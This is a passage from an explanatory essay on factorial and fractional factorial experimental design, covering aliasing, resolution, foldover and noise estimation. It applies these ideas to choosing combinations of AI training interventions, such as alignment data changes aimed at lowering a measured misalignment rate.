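The direction of an interaction can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds. Before post-training, the filter lowered the rate from 44.7 to 30.9 percent without the documents and from 9.2 to 4.2 percent with them. With the documents present, the filter's effect was smaller in percentage points (5.0 against 13.8) but larger in odds, which it multiplied by 0.43 instead of 0.55.

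Yates warned in 1935 that treating effects as additive is a choice "provisionally imposed by the statistician", not a requirement of the data. The better scale depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how many harmful actions a filter will prevent needs percentage points. Someone predicting the same filter's effect on a model with a different starting rate may do better with log-odds.

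Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. With instructions only, the filter lowered the rate when the documents were absent and raised it when they were present throughout training. This reversal may be due to chance, but it will appear on any scale where a higher rate always gets a higher score.

### Neyman's objection and the clinical trials

When Yates presented the 1935 paper to the Royal Statistical Society, the statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that experimenters usually want to know what a treatment does by itself, which a factorial experiment measures poorly. He considered interactions between pairs of factors "practically undetectable" in experiments of the usual size. He constructed a case in which a real interaction failed to reach significance and the main effects were misleading about what each treatment did by itself.

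Yates replied that nobody had claimed the two kinds of effect were the same, and that only a factorial experiment could have revealed the interaction. He added that Neyman had put too much weight on a single trial, since agricultural researchers identify interactions over a series of trials. This second argument is convincing for small fine-tunes, which a team can repeat cheaply, but less so for pretraining, where one unreplicated two-by-two experiment costs about $140,000 at the prices Tice and colleagues assume.

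After the meeting, Yates also added the factor of one half to the definition of an interaction. This halves the standard error, but it halves the estimate too, so the ratio between them, on which a significance test depends, stays the same. VSNi's *The rule of three*, an article about the Rothamsted statisticians, calls the change a "not quite fair" answer to Neyman.

A halved interaction has the same variance as a main effect, 4σ²/*N*, so a team can detect the two equally well if they are equally large. But the interaction is usually smaller. In the invented example of documents and filtering, the main effect of the documents was 16 points and the halved interaction was 4. With four runs and a standard deviation of 2 points between replicates, the main effect is eight standard errors from zero and the interaction is only two. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of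 runs, detecting an effect a quarter as large takes 16 times as many runs.

In 1978, the epidemiologist Richard Peto made the same argument in medicine, recommending factorial trials as a way to get "two independent answers for the price of one". In a well-known example, researchers gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. They mainly wanted to know what each drug did alone. By assuming that the drugs did not interact, they could use every patient in both comparisons, and they later reported that the drugs' effects on deaths seemed to be additive.

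Because this assumption can fail, Green and colleagues wrote in 2002 that factorial designs might be unsuitable for most clinical trials, and Kahan recommended in 2013 that researchers treat the four groups as separate arms and recruit enough patients for each. Walwyn and colleagues reply that these criticisms apply to one use of the design, in which researchers want the effect of a drug alone but calculate its main effect. If researchers want main effects and interactions, as they might when building a treatment from several components, the design works well whether or not the components interact.

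The smoking trial shows what they have in mind. In a simplified version with two kinds of text message, these shares of smokers had stopped smoking a month later:

| | No "opportunity" messages | "Opportunity" messages |
|---|---|---|
| **No "capability" messages** | 41% | 43% |
| **"Capability" messages** | 43% | 31% |

Someone who tested each kind of message alone would have found two small, nonsignificant gains and might have decided to send both, which would have lowered the success rate by 10 points. In the full design, both main effects are about −5 points, and the interaction is significant. The adaptive one-at-a-time method would also have avoided the mistake, because it would have added the second kind of message to the first and then dropped it. But it would have kept the first kind because of a 2-point gain that could easily be chance.

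In alignment training, the choice of design depends on how the team plans to use the result. A developer who plans to combine several interventions into one recipe is in a similar position to the researchers building a treatment from components. Someone who wants to publish the effect of a new filter on an otherwise ordinary model is more like the heart attack researchers, and must either assume that interactions are small or do more runs.

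### Leaving interactions out of the analysis

Economists often run factorial experiments and then ignore the interactions. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found 27 factorial experiments published in five leading journals between 2007 and 2017, and 19 of them left interactions out of the main analysis. Muralidharan and colleagues obtained the data for 15 of these and reanalyzed them with the interactions included. Of the 55 results that had been statistically significant, 29 no longer were, and about a quarter of the estimates changed sign.

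An analysis that leaves out the interaction estimates each treatment's effect averaged over the settings of the other treatments in the experiment, while one that includes it, in the form these economists use, estimates the effect of the treatment alone. None of the 19 papers stated that its estimates were averages of this kind. In the alignment example, a researcher could mislead readers in the same way by reporting only that filtering has a main effect of −0.85 points. That figure suggests filtering does almost nothing, although it removed 4.1 points from the model without documents.

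Some of the 29 results that lost significance probably reflect real effects. In a balanced two-by-two experiment, the standard error for the effect of a treatment alone is √2 times that of its main effect. An estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero would therefore drop to about 1.8 and lose significance, even if the interaction were exactly zero.

Muralidharan and colleagues advise against testing the interaction first and dropping it if it isn't significant, because most experiments are too small to detect an interaction of realistic size. They calculate that detecting an interaction half as large as the effect of a treatment alone takes eight times the sample needed to detect that effect. Researchers who follow this procedure will therefore nearly always drop the interaction, whether or not it exists. When an interaction is significant in a small experiment, its estimated size tends to be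 too large.

If researchers care only about the separate effects, Muralidharan and colleagues suggest leaving the combined group empty and assigning its share of the sample to the other groups, which in effect means changing one intervention at a time. But they also say that ignoring interactions can be acceptable for some purposes, such as looking for promising treatments to test further. This purpose fits many training experiments better than it fits economic policy trials, which researchers usually run only once.

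Another goal is to reduce the average error of the estimates, even if that introduces some bias. This can help a team pick the best of 32 configurations after training each one once. A single score has variance σ². If the team instead predicts each configuration's score from the overall average and the five main effects, the variance is 6σ²/32, or about a fifth as much. The predictions will be biased wherever interventions interact, but when the runs are noisy and the interactions are small, they may still identify a good configuration more reliably than the raw scores.

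In a balanced design, main effects calculated with contrasts like those in the table of signs are the same whether or not the analysis includes interactions. Including them changes only the estimate of the noise and the predictions for particular configurations. If a team reports the score of every configuration, as Tice and colleagues did, readers can calculate whichever effect they need.

### The cost of one more intervention

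Each additional intervention doubles the number of configurations, which is the practical objection to running every combination, but the number of runs doesn't have to grow at first. A team that has already decided on 16 runs can study four interventions instead of two and still measure each main effect with a standard error of half the standard deviation between replicates, though it will have only one run per configuration instead of four. A fifth intervention requires 32 runs, even if 16 would have been precise enough.

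Many of the extra runs provide information that the team may never use. Of the 31 contrasts from five interventions, five are main effects, ten are interactions between pairs, and the other 16 are higher-order interactions. Yates expected higher-order interactions in farming to be absent or too small to matter. If that is also true of training data, those 16 contrasts are of little interest.

Yates gave an example of how much precision a researcher could gain if nothing interacted. To weigh seven light objects on a scale that also needs a zero reading, the obvious method is to weigh each object separately and then take a reading with the scale empty. Yates instead weighed all seven together once, then weighed seven different groups of three. Each object was on the scale in four of the eight weighings, and every other object was present in two of those four and two of the other four. Both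 methods took eight weighings, but the variance of each estimated weight was a quarter as large with Yates's method.

The eight weighings correspond to the eight runs in the table of signs, with the four interaction columns assigned to four more objects. A team that was sure the effects of its interventions added up like weights could test seven interventions in eight runs instead of 128. Yates thought researchers could seldom be so sure, and recommended such designs mainly for preliminary surveys of many factors.

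## The case for running a balanced fraction of the combinations

In a fractional factorial design, the team runs a balanced part of the combinations, chosen so that the effects it cares about are confounded only with effects that are probably small. This assumes less about interactions than Yates's weighing scheme, which assumes there are none, but more than the full factorial, which allows for all of them.

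David Finney, who worked with Yates at Rothamsted, published the idea in 1945. In *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946), he explained its drawback to agricultural researchers: each effect is aliased with one or more others, and the experiment cannot show which of them caused a difference in yield. Finney saw little use for fractions with fewer than five factors. With five or more, an experimenter can choose a fraction in which main effects and two-way interactions are aliased only with higher-order interactions.

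Also in 1946, R. L. Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs for testing up to *N* − 1 factors in *N* runs, where *N* is a multiple of four, so 11 factors need only 12 runs. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, classified fractions by how badly they mix effects together.

### What a fraction takes for granted

Running a fraction of the combinations assumes that few effects matter and that interactions among three or more factors are small. Box and Hunter justified the second assumption by arguing that most processes respond smoothly to a change in temperature, for example, and that two solvents worth comparing usually behave alike in some respects. They treated it as a working assumption to check as results came in.

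*Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs* (Box and Meyer, 1985) discusses one defense of ignoring most interactions, which is that knowledge of the process rules them out. When the National Railway Corporation of Japan tested nine factors in a welding process with 16 runs, the design allowed for only 4 of the 36 possible two-way interactions. Box and Meyer thought an investigator could fairly object to guessing which interactions to include, because someone who needs an experiment to find out which main effects matter is unlikely to know in advance which interactions do.

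They also argued that if only a few factors have an effect, the fraction contains a full factorial in those few, whichever they turn out to be. In the welding experiment, only two of the nine factors clearly affected the average strength of the weld, so the 16 runs amounted to a two-by-two design with four runs per cell. The same would have been true for any other pair of factors.

This defense is weaker for alignment training. The engineers were testing a list of factors, most of which probably had no effect. A team choosing among five promising interventions expects several to work, so it relies more on the assumption that high-order interactions are small.

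### Sixteen runs for five interventions

Suppose the team has these five changes to its training data:

- A: add documents about well-behaved AI systems
- B: filter out stories about hostile ones
- C: insert first-person reflections on values into pretraining documents
- D: add advice conversations to supervised fine-tuning
- E: mix scenarios that reward honesty into reinforcement learning

To halve the 32 runs of the full factorial, the team lists the 16 combinations of A to D and multiplies the four signs in each row to decide whether E is on (E = ABCD).

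| Interventions on | A | B | C | D | E = ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | − | − | − | − | + |
| A | + | − | − | − | − |
| B | − | + | − | − | − |
| A, B, E | + | + | − | − | + |
| C | − | − | + | − | − |
| A, C, E | + | − | + | − | + |
| B, C, E | − | + | + | − | + |
| A, B, C | + | + | + | − | − |
| D | − | − | − | + | − |
| A, D, E | + | − | − | + | + |
| B, D, E | − | + | − | + | + |
| A, B, D | + | + | − | + | − |
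| C, D, E | − | − | + | + | + |
| A, C, D | + | − | + | + | − |
| B, C, D | − | + | + | + | − |
| A, B, C, D, E | + | + | + | + | + |

The team finds the aliases by multiplying columns. Any column times itself gives a column of plus signs, which statisticians write as I. Multiplying both sides of E = ABCD by E gives I = ABCDE, the defining relation of the design, in which ABCDE is called a generator. To find what shares a contrast with A, the team multiplies the relation by A. The two A's on the right cancel, leaving A = BCDE. Similarly, multiplying by AB gives AB = CDE.

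The 16 runs yield 15 contrasts. Five estimate a main effect plus the four-way interaction of the other four interventions, and ten estimate a two-way interaction plus the three-way interaction of the other three. The contrast for A estimates A + BCDE, and repeating all 16 runs would make that estimate more precise without separating the two effects.

These runs include each intervention alone and the full recipe, but not the baseline. Setting E = −ABCD gives the other half: the baseline, the ten pairs and the five models that each lack one intervention. A team that has already trained its baseline, or has done an ablation, can save runs by choosing that half.

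A fraction estimates each contrast as precisely as a full factorial with the same number of runs, with variance 4σ²/*N* in both designs. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) describes this equality as the classical result for designs with equal numbers of experimental units.

### Eight runs and what they mix together

To halve the design again, the team writes out the eight combinations of A, B and C and sets D = AB and E = AC. The last column of this table lists the run with every sign reversed, which is useful later.

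| Interventions on | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | On in the reversed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, E | − | − | − | + | + | A, B, C |
| A | + | − | − | − | − | B, C, D, E |
| B, E | − | + | − | − | + | A, C, D |
| A, B, D | + | + | − | + | − | C, E |
| C, D | − | − | + | + | − | A, B, E |
| A, C, E | + | − | + | − | + | B, D |
| B, C | − | + | + | − | − | A, D, E |
| A, B, C, D, E | + | + | + | + | + | none |

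The two rules give I = ABD and I = ACE. Their product must also equal I, and since the A's cancel, it is BCDE. The full defining relation is I = ABD = ACE = BCDE, so every effect now has three aliases. For A, they are BD, CE and ABCDE. Leaving out interactions among three or more interventions, the seven contrasts estimate these sums:

| Contrast | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| **A** | A + BD + CE |
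| **B** | B + AD |
| **C** | C + AE |
| **D** | D + AB |
| **E** | E + AC |
| **BC** | BC + DE |
| **BE** | BE + CD |

The fourth line could lead to a wrong conclusion. When Tice and colleagues added documents throughout training, the halved interaction between documents and filtering was +3.25 points. If that interaction is real, advice conversations that lower the misalignment rate by 3 points would appear to have almost no effect here.

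The team can avoid this problem by relabeling. If it suspects that documents and filtering interact, it can call them B and C, so that their interaction shares a contrast with DE instead of a main effect. It can also choose the signs so that certain combinations never occur. *Fractional factorial designs*, a chapter of online course notes, has an exercise in which switching on A, B and D together, or A, C and E together, may be disastrous. The reversed runs in the last column contain neither combination.

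At the prices Tice and colleagues assume, eight runs from scratch cost $280,000, a quarter of the cost of the full factorial.

### Resolution

Box and Hunter used one number, the resolution, to summarize how severely a design confounds effects. It is the number of letters in the shortest term of the design's defining relation, not counting I, and is usually written as a Roman numeral.

| Resolution | Example with five interventions | Main effects share contrasts with | Two-way interactions share contrasts with |
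|---|---|---|---|
| **III** | 8 runs, I = ABD = ACE = BCDE | two-way interactions | main effects and each other |
| **IV** | 16 runs, I = BCDE | three-way interactions | each other |
| **V** | 16 runs, I = ABCDE | four-way interactions | three-way interactions |

In a design of resolution *R*, an effect of *p* factors never shares a contrast with an effect of fewer than *R* − *p* factors. The runs also form a full factorial in any *R* − 1 of the factors, so if one of the five interventions turns out to have no effect, the resolution V design is a full factorial in the other four.

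Sixteen runs can test up to 15 interventions at resolution III and 8 at resolution IV, but only 5 at resolution V, because five main effects and ten two-way interactions use all 15 contrasts. Testing eight interventions at resolution V takes 64 runs.

Running half the combinations of six factors gives a better resolution than V. Walwyn and colleagues describe ENACT, an experiment on how to present the results of clinical audits. It assigned 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes, such as adding a patient's voice or suggesting specific actions. In this half, two-way interactions were confounded only with four-way ones. The researchers used half the combinations for logistical reasons and wanted only to find the leading candidates for a real-world trial.

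### A second set with the signs reversed

After eight runs, A may seem to help, but the team may suspect that the interaction BD or CE is responsible. It can then train the eight reversed runs in the last column of the table. Reversing every sign changes the sign of A but not of the products BD and CE, because both signs in each product flip. The contrast for A in the new set therefore estimates A − BD − CE. If the first set gives −6 points and the second gives −14, the main effect of A is half the sum, −10, and BD + CE is half the difference, +4.

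The same arithmetic separates all five main effects from the two-way interactions and isolates AB, AC, AD and AE. The other six two-way interactions fall into three pairs whose members cannot be separated from each other (BC and DE, BD and CE, BE and CD), because the combined design has the defining relation I = BCDE. The team should therefore give the letter A to the intervention it most expects to interact with others. The team calculates each contrast within each set before combining the results, so an overall difference between the two batches of runs cancels out.

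The team now has 16 runs at resolution IV. If it had committed to 16 at the start, it could have had resolution V. Its approach let it stop after eight runs if it chose to, but left some pairwise interactions confounded with each other. Training the resolution V runs in a particular order would not avoid this tradeoff, because any balanced half of that design either holds one intervention constant or confounds two of them.

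Box and Hunter give an example from a new chemical plant where filtration took much too long. The engineers suspected seven causes, including the water supply, the filtration temperature and how fast workers added caustic soda. They tested all seven in eight runs, and three contrasts stood out. Adding the soda slowly seemed to cut filtration time by 22.8 minutes, a higher temperature by 16.6 and well water by 10.9.

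The obvious reading was that all three mattered. After the eight reversed runs, the estimated effect of temperature fell to 0.4 minutes. The 16.2 minutes that had made it look important belonged to a group of three interactions, and the most plausible was between the water and the soda. These are the average times, in minutes:

| | Town water | Well water |
|---|---|---|
| **Soda added fast** | 68.5 | 78.0 |
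| **Soda added slowly** | 65.4 | 42.6 |

By these averages, well water alone slows filtration and slow addition alone saves only 3 minutes, so an engineer testing one change at a time could easily have dismissed both. The plant then ran trials with just these two changes together, and filtration took about 40 minutes. Box and Hunter called these trials the crucial test because the other two interactions in the group could also have explained the earlier data.

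### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used the 16-run resolution V design to test changes to a language model's architecture and optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates). The outcome was loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, in units called nats. Lower is better. The five changes were:

- Experts: most feed-forward layers become sets of 32 small networks, and each token passes through three of them plus a shared one
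- Muon: a different optimizer, with its own learning rate, updates the main weight matrices
- Hybrid: Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of fixed size, replaces six of the eight attention layers
- Normalization: the model rescales the outputs of its sub-layers as well as their inputs
- Gate: learned values between 0 and 1 scale the output of each attention layer, and other layers become narrower to pay for the extra parameters

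Each model used about 51 million parameters per token and trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Sengupta ran all 16 configurations with two seeds, for 32 runs in total. These are the main effects:

| Change | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| **Muon** | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| **Hybrid** | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| **Normalization** | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
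| **Gate** | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |

Sengupta calculated a 95 percent margin of ±0.0043 for these means, allowing for 15 comparisons. The effect of every change except the gate is well outside that margin. The experts had an advantage because models with them had about 161 million parameters in total, roughly three times as many as models without them.

Six of the ten two-way contrasts were also outside the margin, and all six had the same sign with both seeds:

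| Interaction | Shares its contrast with | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Muon × hybrid** | gate × normalization × experts | +0.0106 | +0.0139 | +0.0122 |
| **Gate × Muon** | normalization × experts × hybrid | +0.0108 | +0.0124 | +0.0116 |
| **Normalization × experts** | gate × Muon × hybrid | −0.0124 | −0.0099 | −0.0111 |
| **Muon × experts** | gate × normalization × hybrid | −0.0094 | −0.0090 | −0.0092 |
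| **Gate × experts** | Muon × normalization × hybrid | −0.0073 | −0.0063 | −0.0068 |
| **Gate × normalization** | Muon × experts × hybrid | −0.0063 | −0.0041 | −0.0052 |

If the three-way interactions are negligible, Muon lowers the loss by about 0.063 nats without the hybrid layers and 0.038 with them. But normalization and experts each work better when the other is present. Sengupta concluded that the large gains mostly combine, and that the interactions matter when a developer is weighing smaller refinements.

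The gate's effect depended on the starting point. Averaged over the 16 configurations, it gave no useful improvement. But in a separate comparison, Sengupta added it alone to a baseline without any of the changes, and the loss fell by 0.019 nats. A developer who had run only that test would have adopted the gate.

The study's two-way interactions do not explain this difference. Subtracting the gate's halved interactions, including a small one with the hybrid layers (+0.0012), from its main effect gives a predicted change of 0.0018 − (0.0116 − 0.0052 − 0.0068 + 0.0012), or +0.0010 nats. The measured change was −0.019 nats. The gap of 0.020 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although it depends on a single baseline run.

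The remaining explanation is interactions among three or more changes, which the design assumes are negligible. Sixteen of these contribute to the gap, and if they all shifted it in the same direction, an average of just over 0.001 nats each would be enough to explain it. Effects that small would be undetectable individually, but together they reversed the conclusion about the gate.

Sengupta could have run all 32 combinations once for the same compute. Every contrast would have had the same precision, with nothing aliased. Running 16 combinations with two seeds each instead measured the noise directly and showed that the small interactions were reproducible. It could not show whether dropping the gate from the full recipe would help. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 with both seeds, but the version without the gate was in the half that Sengupta did not run.

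### Estimating noise without repeats

With one run of each configuration, the average and the 15 contrasts use up all the information in 16 runs, leaving nothing from which to calculate the noise. Experimenters get around this by assuming that most of the contrasts are noise. Lenth (1989), in *Quick and Easy Analysis of Unreplicated Factorials*, turned this assumption into a short calculation, which Minitab's *Methods and formulas for the effects plots in Analyze Factorial Design* sets out in steps. Applied to Sengupta's results for seed 0, it goes as follows:

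1. Ignore the signs of the 15 contrasts and take their median, 0.0094.
2. Multiply it by 1.5, which gives 0.0141. (The median size of normally distributed noise is about two-thirds of its standard deviation, and the 1.5 corrects for this.)
3. Drop every contrast larger than 2.5 times that figure, or about 0.035. This removes experts, Muon and hybrid.
4. Take the median of the remaining 12, which is 0.0068, and multiply it by 1.5 again.

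The method gives an estimated standard error of 0.0102 nats for a contrast. In a 16-run design, this standard error is half the standard deviation between runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.020, compared with 0.0036 from the repeated runs.

The estimate is almost six times too high because most of the contrasts reflected real effects, and the method counted the small ones as random error. Ten of the 15 contrasts, about two-thirds, were outside the margin that Sengupta calculated from the repeats. Box and Meyer had looked at published fractional experiments and suggested that 15 to 45 percent of effects are typically active.

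The mistake makes a team too cautious. The usual margin is Lenth's figure times a value from the *t* distribution, here 2.57, which gives 0.026 nats. Normalization's effect of 0.019 would have failed the test, even though normalization helped by nearly the same amount with both seeds.

Estimating the error doesn't require repeating every run. Box and Hunter recommended duplicating selected runs, and part of Sengupta's estimate came from running the hybrid-only configuration five times. The resolution IV design with I = BCDE also leaves three contrasts that contain only three-way interactions, such as ABC with ADE. The course notes use these contrasts to estimate the error in an experiment on heat-treated springs, as Yates did with the sugar beet trial, but three contrasts give only a rough estimate.

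### Four add-ons for a coding agent

Ho and colleagues tested a fraction of the possible combinations of four add-ons to their coding agent, which writes input files for scientific simulators. The add-ons were a search tool for documentation (retrieval), a cheat sheet in the prompt (memory), a validator the agent can call, and a stop hook that prevents the agent from finishing until its files pass a check. They did not train the underlying model, so runs took little compute, and they ran each configuration three times.

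One study tested eight of the 16 combinations of four add-ons in a resolution IV design: no add-ons, all six pairs, and all four together. On 17 validation tasks for a geophysics simulator called GEOS, scored from 0 to 1 by similarity to a correct file, the main effects were −0.037 for retrieval, +0.011 for the validator, +0.008 for memory and −0.008 for the stop hook. Judging by the spread between repeated runs, the standard error of these effects is about 0.009, so only the harm from retrieval is clear.

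Ho and colleagues then added a ninth configuration, with everything except retrieval, which they describe as the best according to the main effects. But their validation results favor leaving out the stop hook too. The configuration with only the validator and memory was already among the eight and had the highest score, 0.921, compared with 0.911 for the added one. On ten harder held-out tasks, the added configuration scored higher, 0.783 to 0.768. These differences are mostly within the noise.

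The design worked much better in a second simulator, OpenFOAM. The stop hook raised the average score by 0.168, and the other three add-ons changed it by less than 0.01. Main effects alone predict a score of 0.854 for the configuration missing from the fraction, close to its actual score of 0.847.

Ho and colleagues used the fraction to find out whether any two add-ons help only in combination, but it was less suited to that question. At resolution IV, the interaction between retrieval and the stop hook, for example, is estimated from the same contrast as the interaction between the validator and memory. They could tell from the eight runs that some pair interacts, but not which pair.

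Their experiment on a third simulator, LAMMPS, was not balanced. They ran six configurations with each of two models, and memory was on in every configuration except the one with no add-ons. For the DeepSeek model, they report that memory had the largest effect, +2.13 on a ten-point scale. That figure is the average score of the five configurations with memory minus the score of the one without it. Each of the five also had retrieval or the stop hook, so we can't tell from these runs how much memory contributed by itself.

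### Whether alignment interventions interact too much

Someone might object that alignment interventions are a poor fit for fractions. They often target the same behavior, so each one leaves less for the others to do. Suppose, as an invented example, that the baseline rate is 40 percent and each of the five interventions halves whatever remains. In percentage points, the effects are then:

| Order of effect | Size of each |
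|---|---|
| **Main effects** | −6.3 |
| **Two-way interactions** | +2.1 |
| **Three-way interactions** | −0.7 |
| **Four-way interactions** | +0.2 |

Every possible interaction is present, but each order of interaction is a third the size of the one below it. The eight-run design estimates the effect of A as −2.2 instead of −6.3, because its contrast for A includes two two-way interactions. The 16-run resolution V design gives −6.1. If the team analyzes the logarithm of the rate, the interactions vanish and even eight runs give the right answer.

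Overlap of this kind therefore rules out resolution III, at least when effects are measured in percentage points, but not resolution V. Interventions that work only in combination are harder to handle. If the rate falls only when A, B and C are all on, their three main effects, three two-way interactions and three-way interaction are all the same size. The resolution V design would then show the three-way interaction as an interaction between D and E, even though neither has any effect.

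*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) has a similar limitation. It uses small training runs to choose the proportions of sources in pretraining data, and fits a model with individual effects and two-way interactions. This reduced the number of runs needed to rank mixtures, but the model may fail if higher-order interactions or thresholds dominate. Few experiments address how often they dominate in alignment training.

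Some choices, such as the dose of an intervention, don't suit a two-level fraction even without strong interactions. In *Evaluating Designs for Hyperparameter Tuning in Deep Neural Networks*, Shi, Chiu and Xu (2023) tried to predict how accurately a small network would read handwritten digits across the whole range of five numerical settings, such as the learning rate. The prediction error, on a transformed scale, was 0.183 with 32 runs at only the highest and lowest values, compared with 0.097 with 32 runs spread over the range.

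Another difficulty is a limit on how many interventions a model can have at once, because a balanced fraction turns each one on in half the runs. *TCARD* (2026) constructs a nearly balanced design with 21 runs for 15 candidate instructions when a prompt can hold only three. An alignment team would face the same problem if its interventions competed for a fixed share of the training text.

For ordinary on/off interventions, follow-up runs limit the risk. A team with 16 runs at resolution V can complete the factorial by training the other 16 combinations, which removes all the aliasing but doubles the number of runs. It can instead train just one of them, ideally the configuration it wants to adopt, and compare the score with the prediction from the first 16 runs. Sengupta's baseline was a check of this kind, and its score differed from the prediction by 0.020 nats.

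A single check detects only large errors. A prediction that includes all the main effects and two-way interactions is as noisy as one run. If the standard deviation between replicates is 2 points, the gap between prediction and result therefore has a standard error of 2.8 points. The team would notice if the new model did 10 points worse than predicted, but it could easily miss a shortfall of 3.

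## The case for letting early results choose the next runs

A team that uses a balanced design fixes its list of runs before training any models, when it knows least about its interventions. After eight runs it may be fairly sure that two of them do nothing and that the dose of a third was far too low, yet it still has to do eight more runs at those settings. It could instead train a few models and use the results to decide what to train next. The adaptive one-at-a-time method does this on a small scale, with the team using each result to decide whether to keep one change. In other methods, the team uses early results to pick whole batches of runs or to decide how long to train each model.

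### Lessons from the chemical industry

When the statistician George Box joined the British chemical company ICI in 1948 and suggested designed experiments, the chemists replied, "Oh, we've tried that and it didn't work." Box (1999) explains in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II* that they had planned one enormous factorial experiment covering every factor anyone thought important, at several levels each. After a few runs they would realize that they needed much higher pressures or had left out something that mattered, and they gave up on the plan.

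In a field trial, a researcher sows a season's plots together and harvests them together, so the results from one plot can't change the treatment of another. It therefore makes sense to plan the whole trial in advance and save new ideas for next year. The ICI chemists had results within days, sometimes within minutes. They thought that using statistics would mean giving up the advantage of quick results, and Box agreed that they should keep it.

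Box and K. B. Wilson, an ICI chemist, published their solution in 1951. The experimenter begins with a small fractional factorial design, with two levels per factor, and estimates the main effects. The next runs change all the factors at once, each in proportion to its estimated effect, and continue in that direction for as long as the results improve. The experimenter then adds runs around the new position to fit a curved surface, which can locate the best settings. A few final runs check the surface's predictions. In a demonstration with paper helicopters, one fractional design and the steps that followed raised the flight time from 2.23 to 3.47 seconds in 21 runs.

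Box and Wilson expected the method to be useful where experiments run in sequence and the error is fairly small. If the error is large, the first fraction may send the next runs in the wrong direction. Box later turned the idea into a rule of thumb in the textbook *Statistics for Experimenters* (1978), written with William Hunter and J. Stuart Hunter, that the first experiment should use no more than about a quarter of the budget.

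Short fine-tunes give results quickly, as the work at ICI did, while long pretraining runs are closer to farming. For slow runs, a team can train several at once in batches, which is faster than training them one at a time and still lets the team use each batch's results to choose the next.

### Screening in stages

In a talk from the 1950s, reissued as *Integration of Techniques in Process Development* (Box, 1991), Box described an experimenter with ten variables who expects only about three to matter. The experimenter starts with a fraction that could later form part of a larger design, and chooses the second fraction after seeing the results of the first. The sign-reversed runs that explained Box and Hunter's slow filtration are one possible second fraction. For ten alignment interventions and a budget of 48 runs, a staged plan might look like this:

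1. Screen all ten interventions in 12 runs, using one of Plackett and Burman's designs, and drop those that seem to do little.
2. Train all 16 combinations of the best four, which gives every interaction among them.
3. Spend 12 runs on whatever the results suggest, such as a higher dose of the best intervention or a new idea.
4. Train the chosen recipe four more times with new seeds, and the baseline four times.

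If replicates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, each main effect in the first stage has a standard error of 1.2 points. Suppose the team keeps every intervention that appears to lower the misalignment rate by at least 2 points. It then has a 4 percent chance of keeping an intervention with no effect and about a 20 percent chance of dropping one that truly lowers the rate by 3 points. With a threshold of 1 point, those chances become 19 percent and 4 percent. The lower threshold is usually better for screening, because the team can still drop a useless intervention later, but later stages won't test a useful one that it has already dropped.

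Interactions also affect the first stage, though less severely than in the eight-run fraction for five interventions. In the 12-run design, each two-way interaction shifts the estimated main effects of all the other interventions by a third of its size, up or down, so a halved interaction of 3 points shifts each estimate by 1 point. Box also notes that the 12 runs contain all eight combinations of any three interventions, which may be enough if only three of the ten matter.

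The training code or the test may change between stages. Repeating the baseline in each stage would reveal such a change, but it would take a few extra runs.

### Successive halving

Staged screening saves compute by testing fewer combinations. Successive halving, which machine learning researchers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, saves it by giving less training to recipes that start badly. The team trains every recipe for a short time, drops the worse half, doubles the training for the rest and repeats. This table follows 16 recipes, where a full run takes 8 units of training:

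| Round | Recipes | Training each has had by the end | Units if each round starts afresh | Units if runs continue from checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| **2** | 8 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| **3** | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| **4** | 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| **Total** | | | **64** | **40** |

Training all 16 recipes to the end would take 128 units, so the method saves half the compute if each round restarts training from scratch and more than two-thirds if it continues the earlier runs.

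Evidence from pretraining suggests that a team can usually continue its existing runs instead of starting afresh, which saves compute. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, so a model that has completed a 1-unit run differs from one that is an eighth of the way through an 8-unit run. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used small models to predict which pretraining dataset would be best for a larger one, and found that unfinished checkpoints gave predictions as good as those of finished models that had used the same compute.

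The best recipe has to survive three cuts. If it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each one, independently of the others, it reaches the end 73 percent of the time. Recipes that start slowly have worse odds. An intervention in reinforcement learning has no effect during pretraining, so the "units" would have to be units of reinforcement learning, with every recipe starting from the same checkpoint.

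Successive halving also gives little information about why a recipe won. Suppose the 16 recipes are the balanced fraction for five interventions. After the first round, the team can calculate all the main effects, but only for models with one unit of training. By the last round, the team has only two models, which probably differ in several interventions at once.

### Search guided by a model of past results

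Another approach is to fit a statistical model to all the results so far and let it choose the next recipe. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, used this approach to post-train small Qwen3 models for mathematics, coding and science. A language model acting as an agent first drew up a list of options: datasets, ways of generating more data, proportions and training settings. A recipe takes one option for each decision. The search then repeated these steps:

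1. The agent reads a summary of earlier trials and proposes several recipes.
2. For each subject, a random forest (24 small decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the past trials) predicts how well each recipe would score. Where the trees disagree, the prediction is uncertain.
3. The program picks the recipe with the largest expected improvement on the results so far.
4. It trains a model on that recipe, tests it and adds the scores to the record. Any newly generated dataset becomes an option for later recipes.

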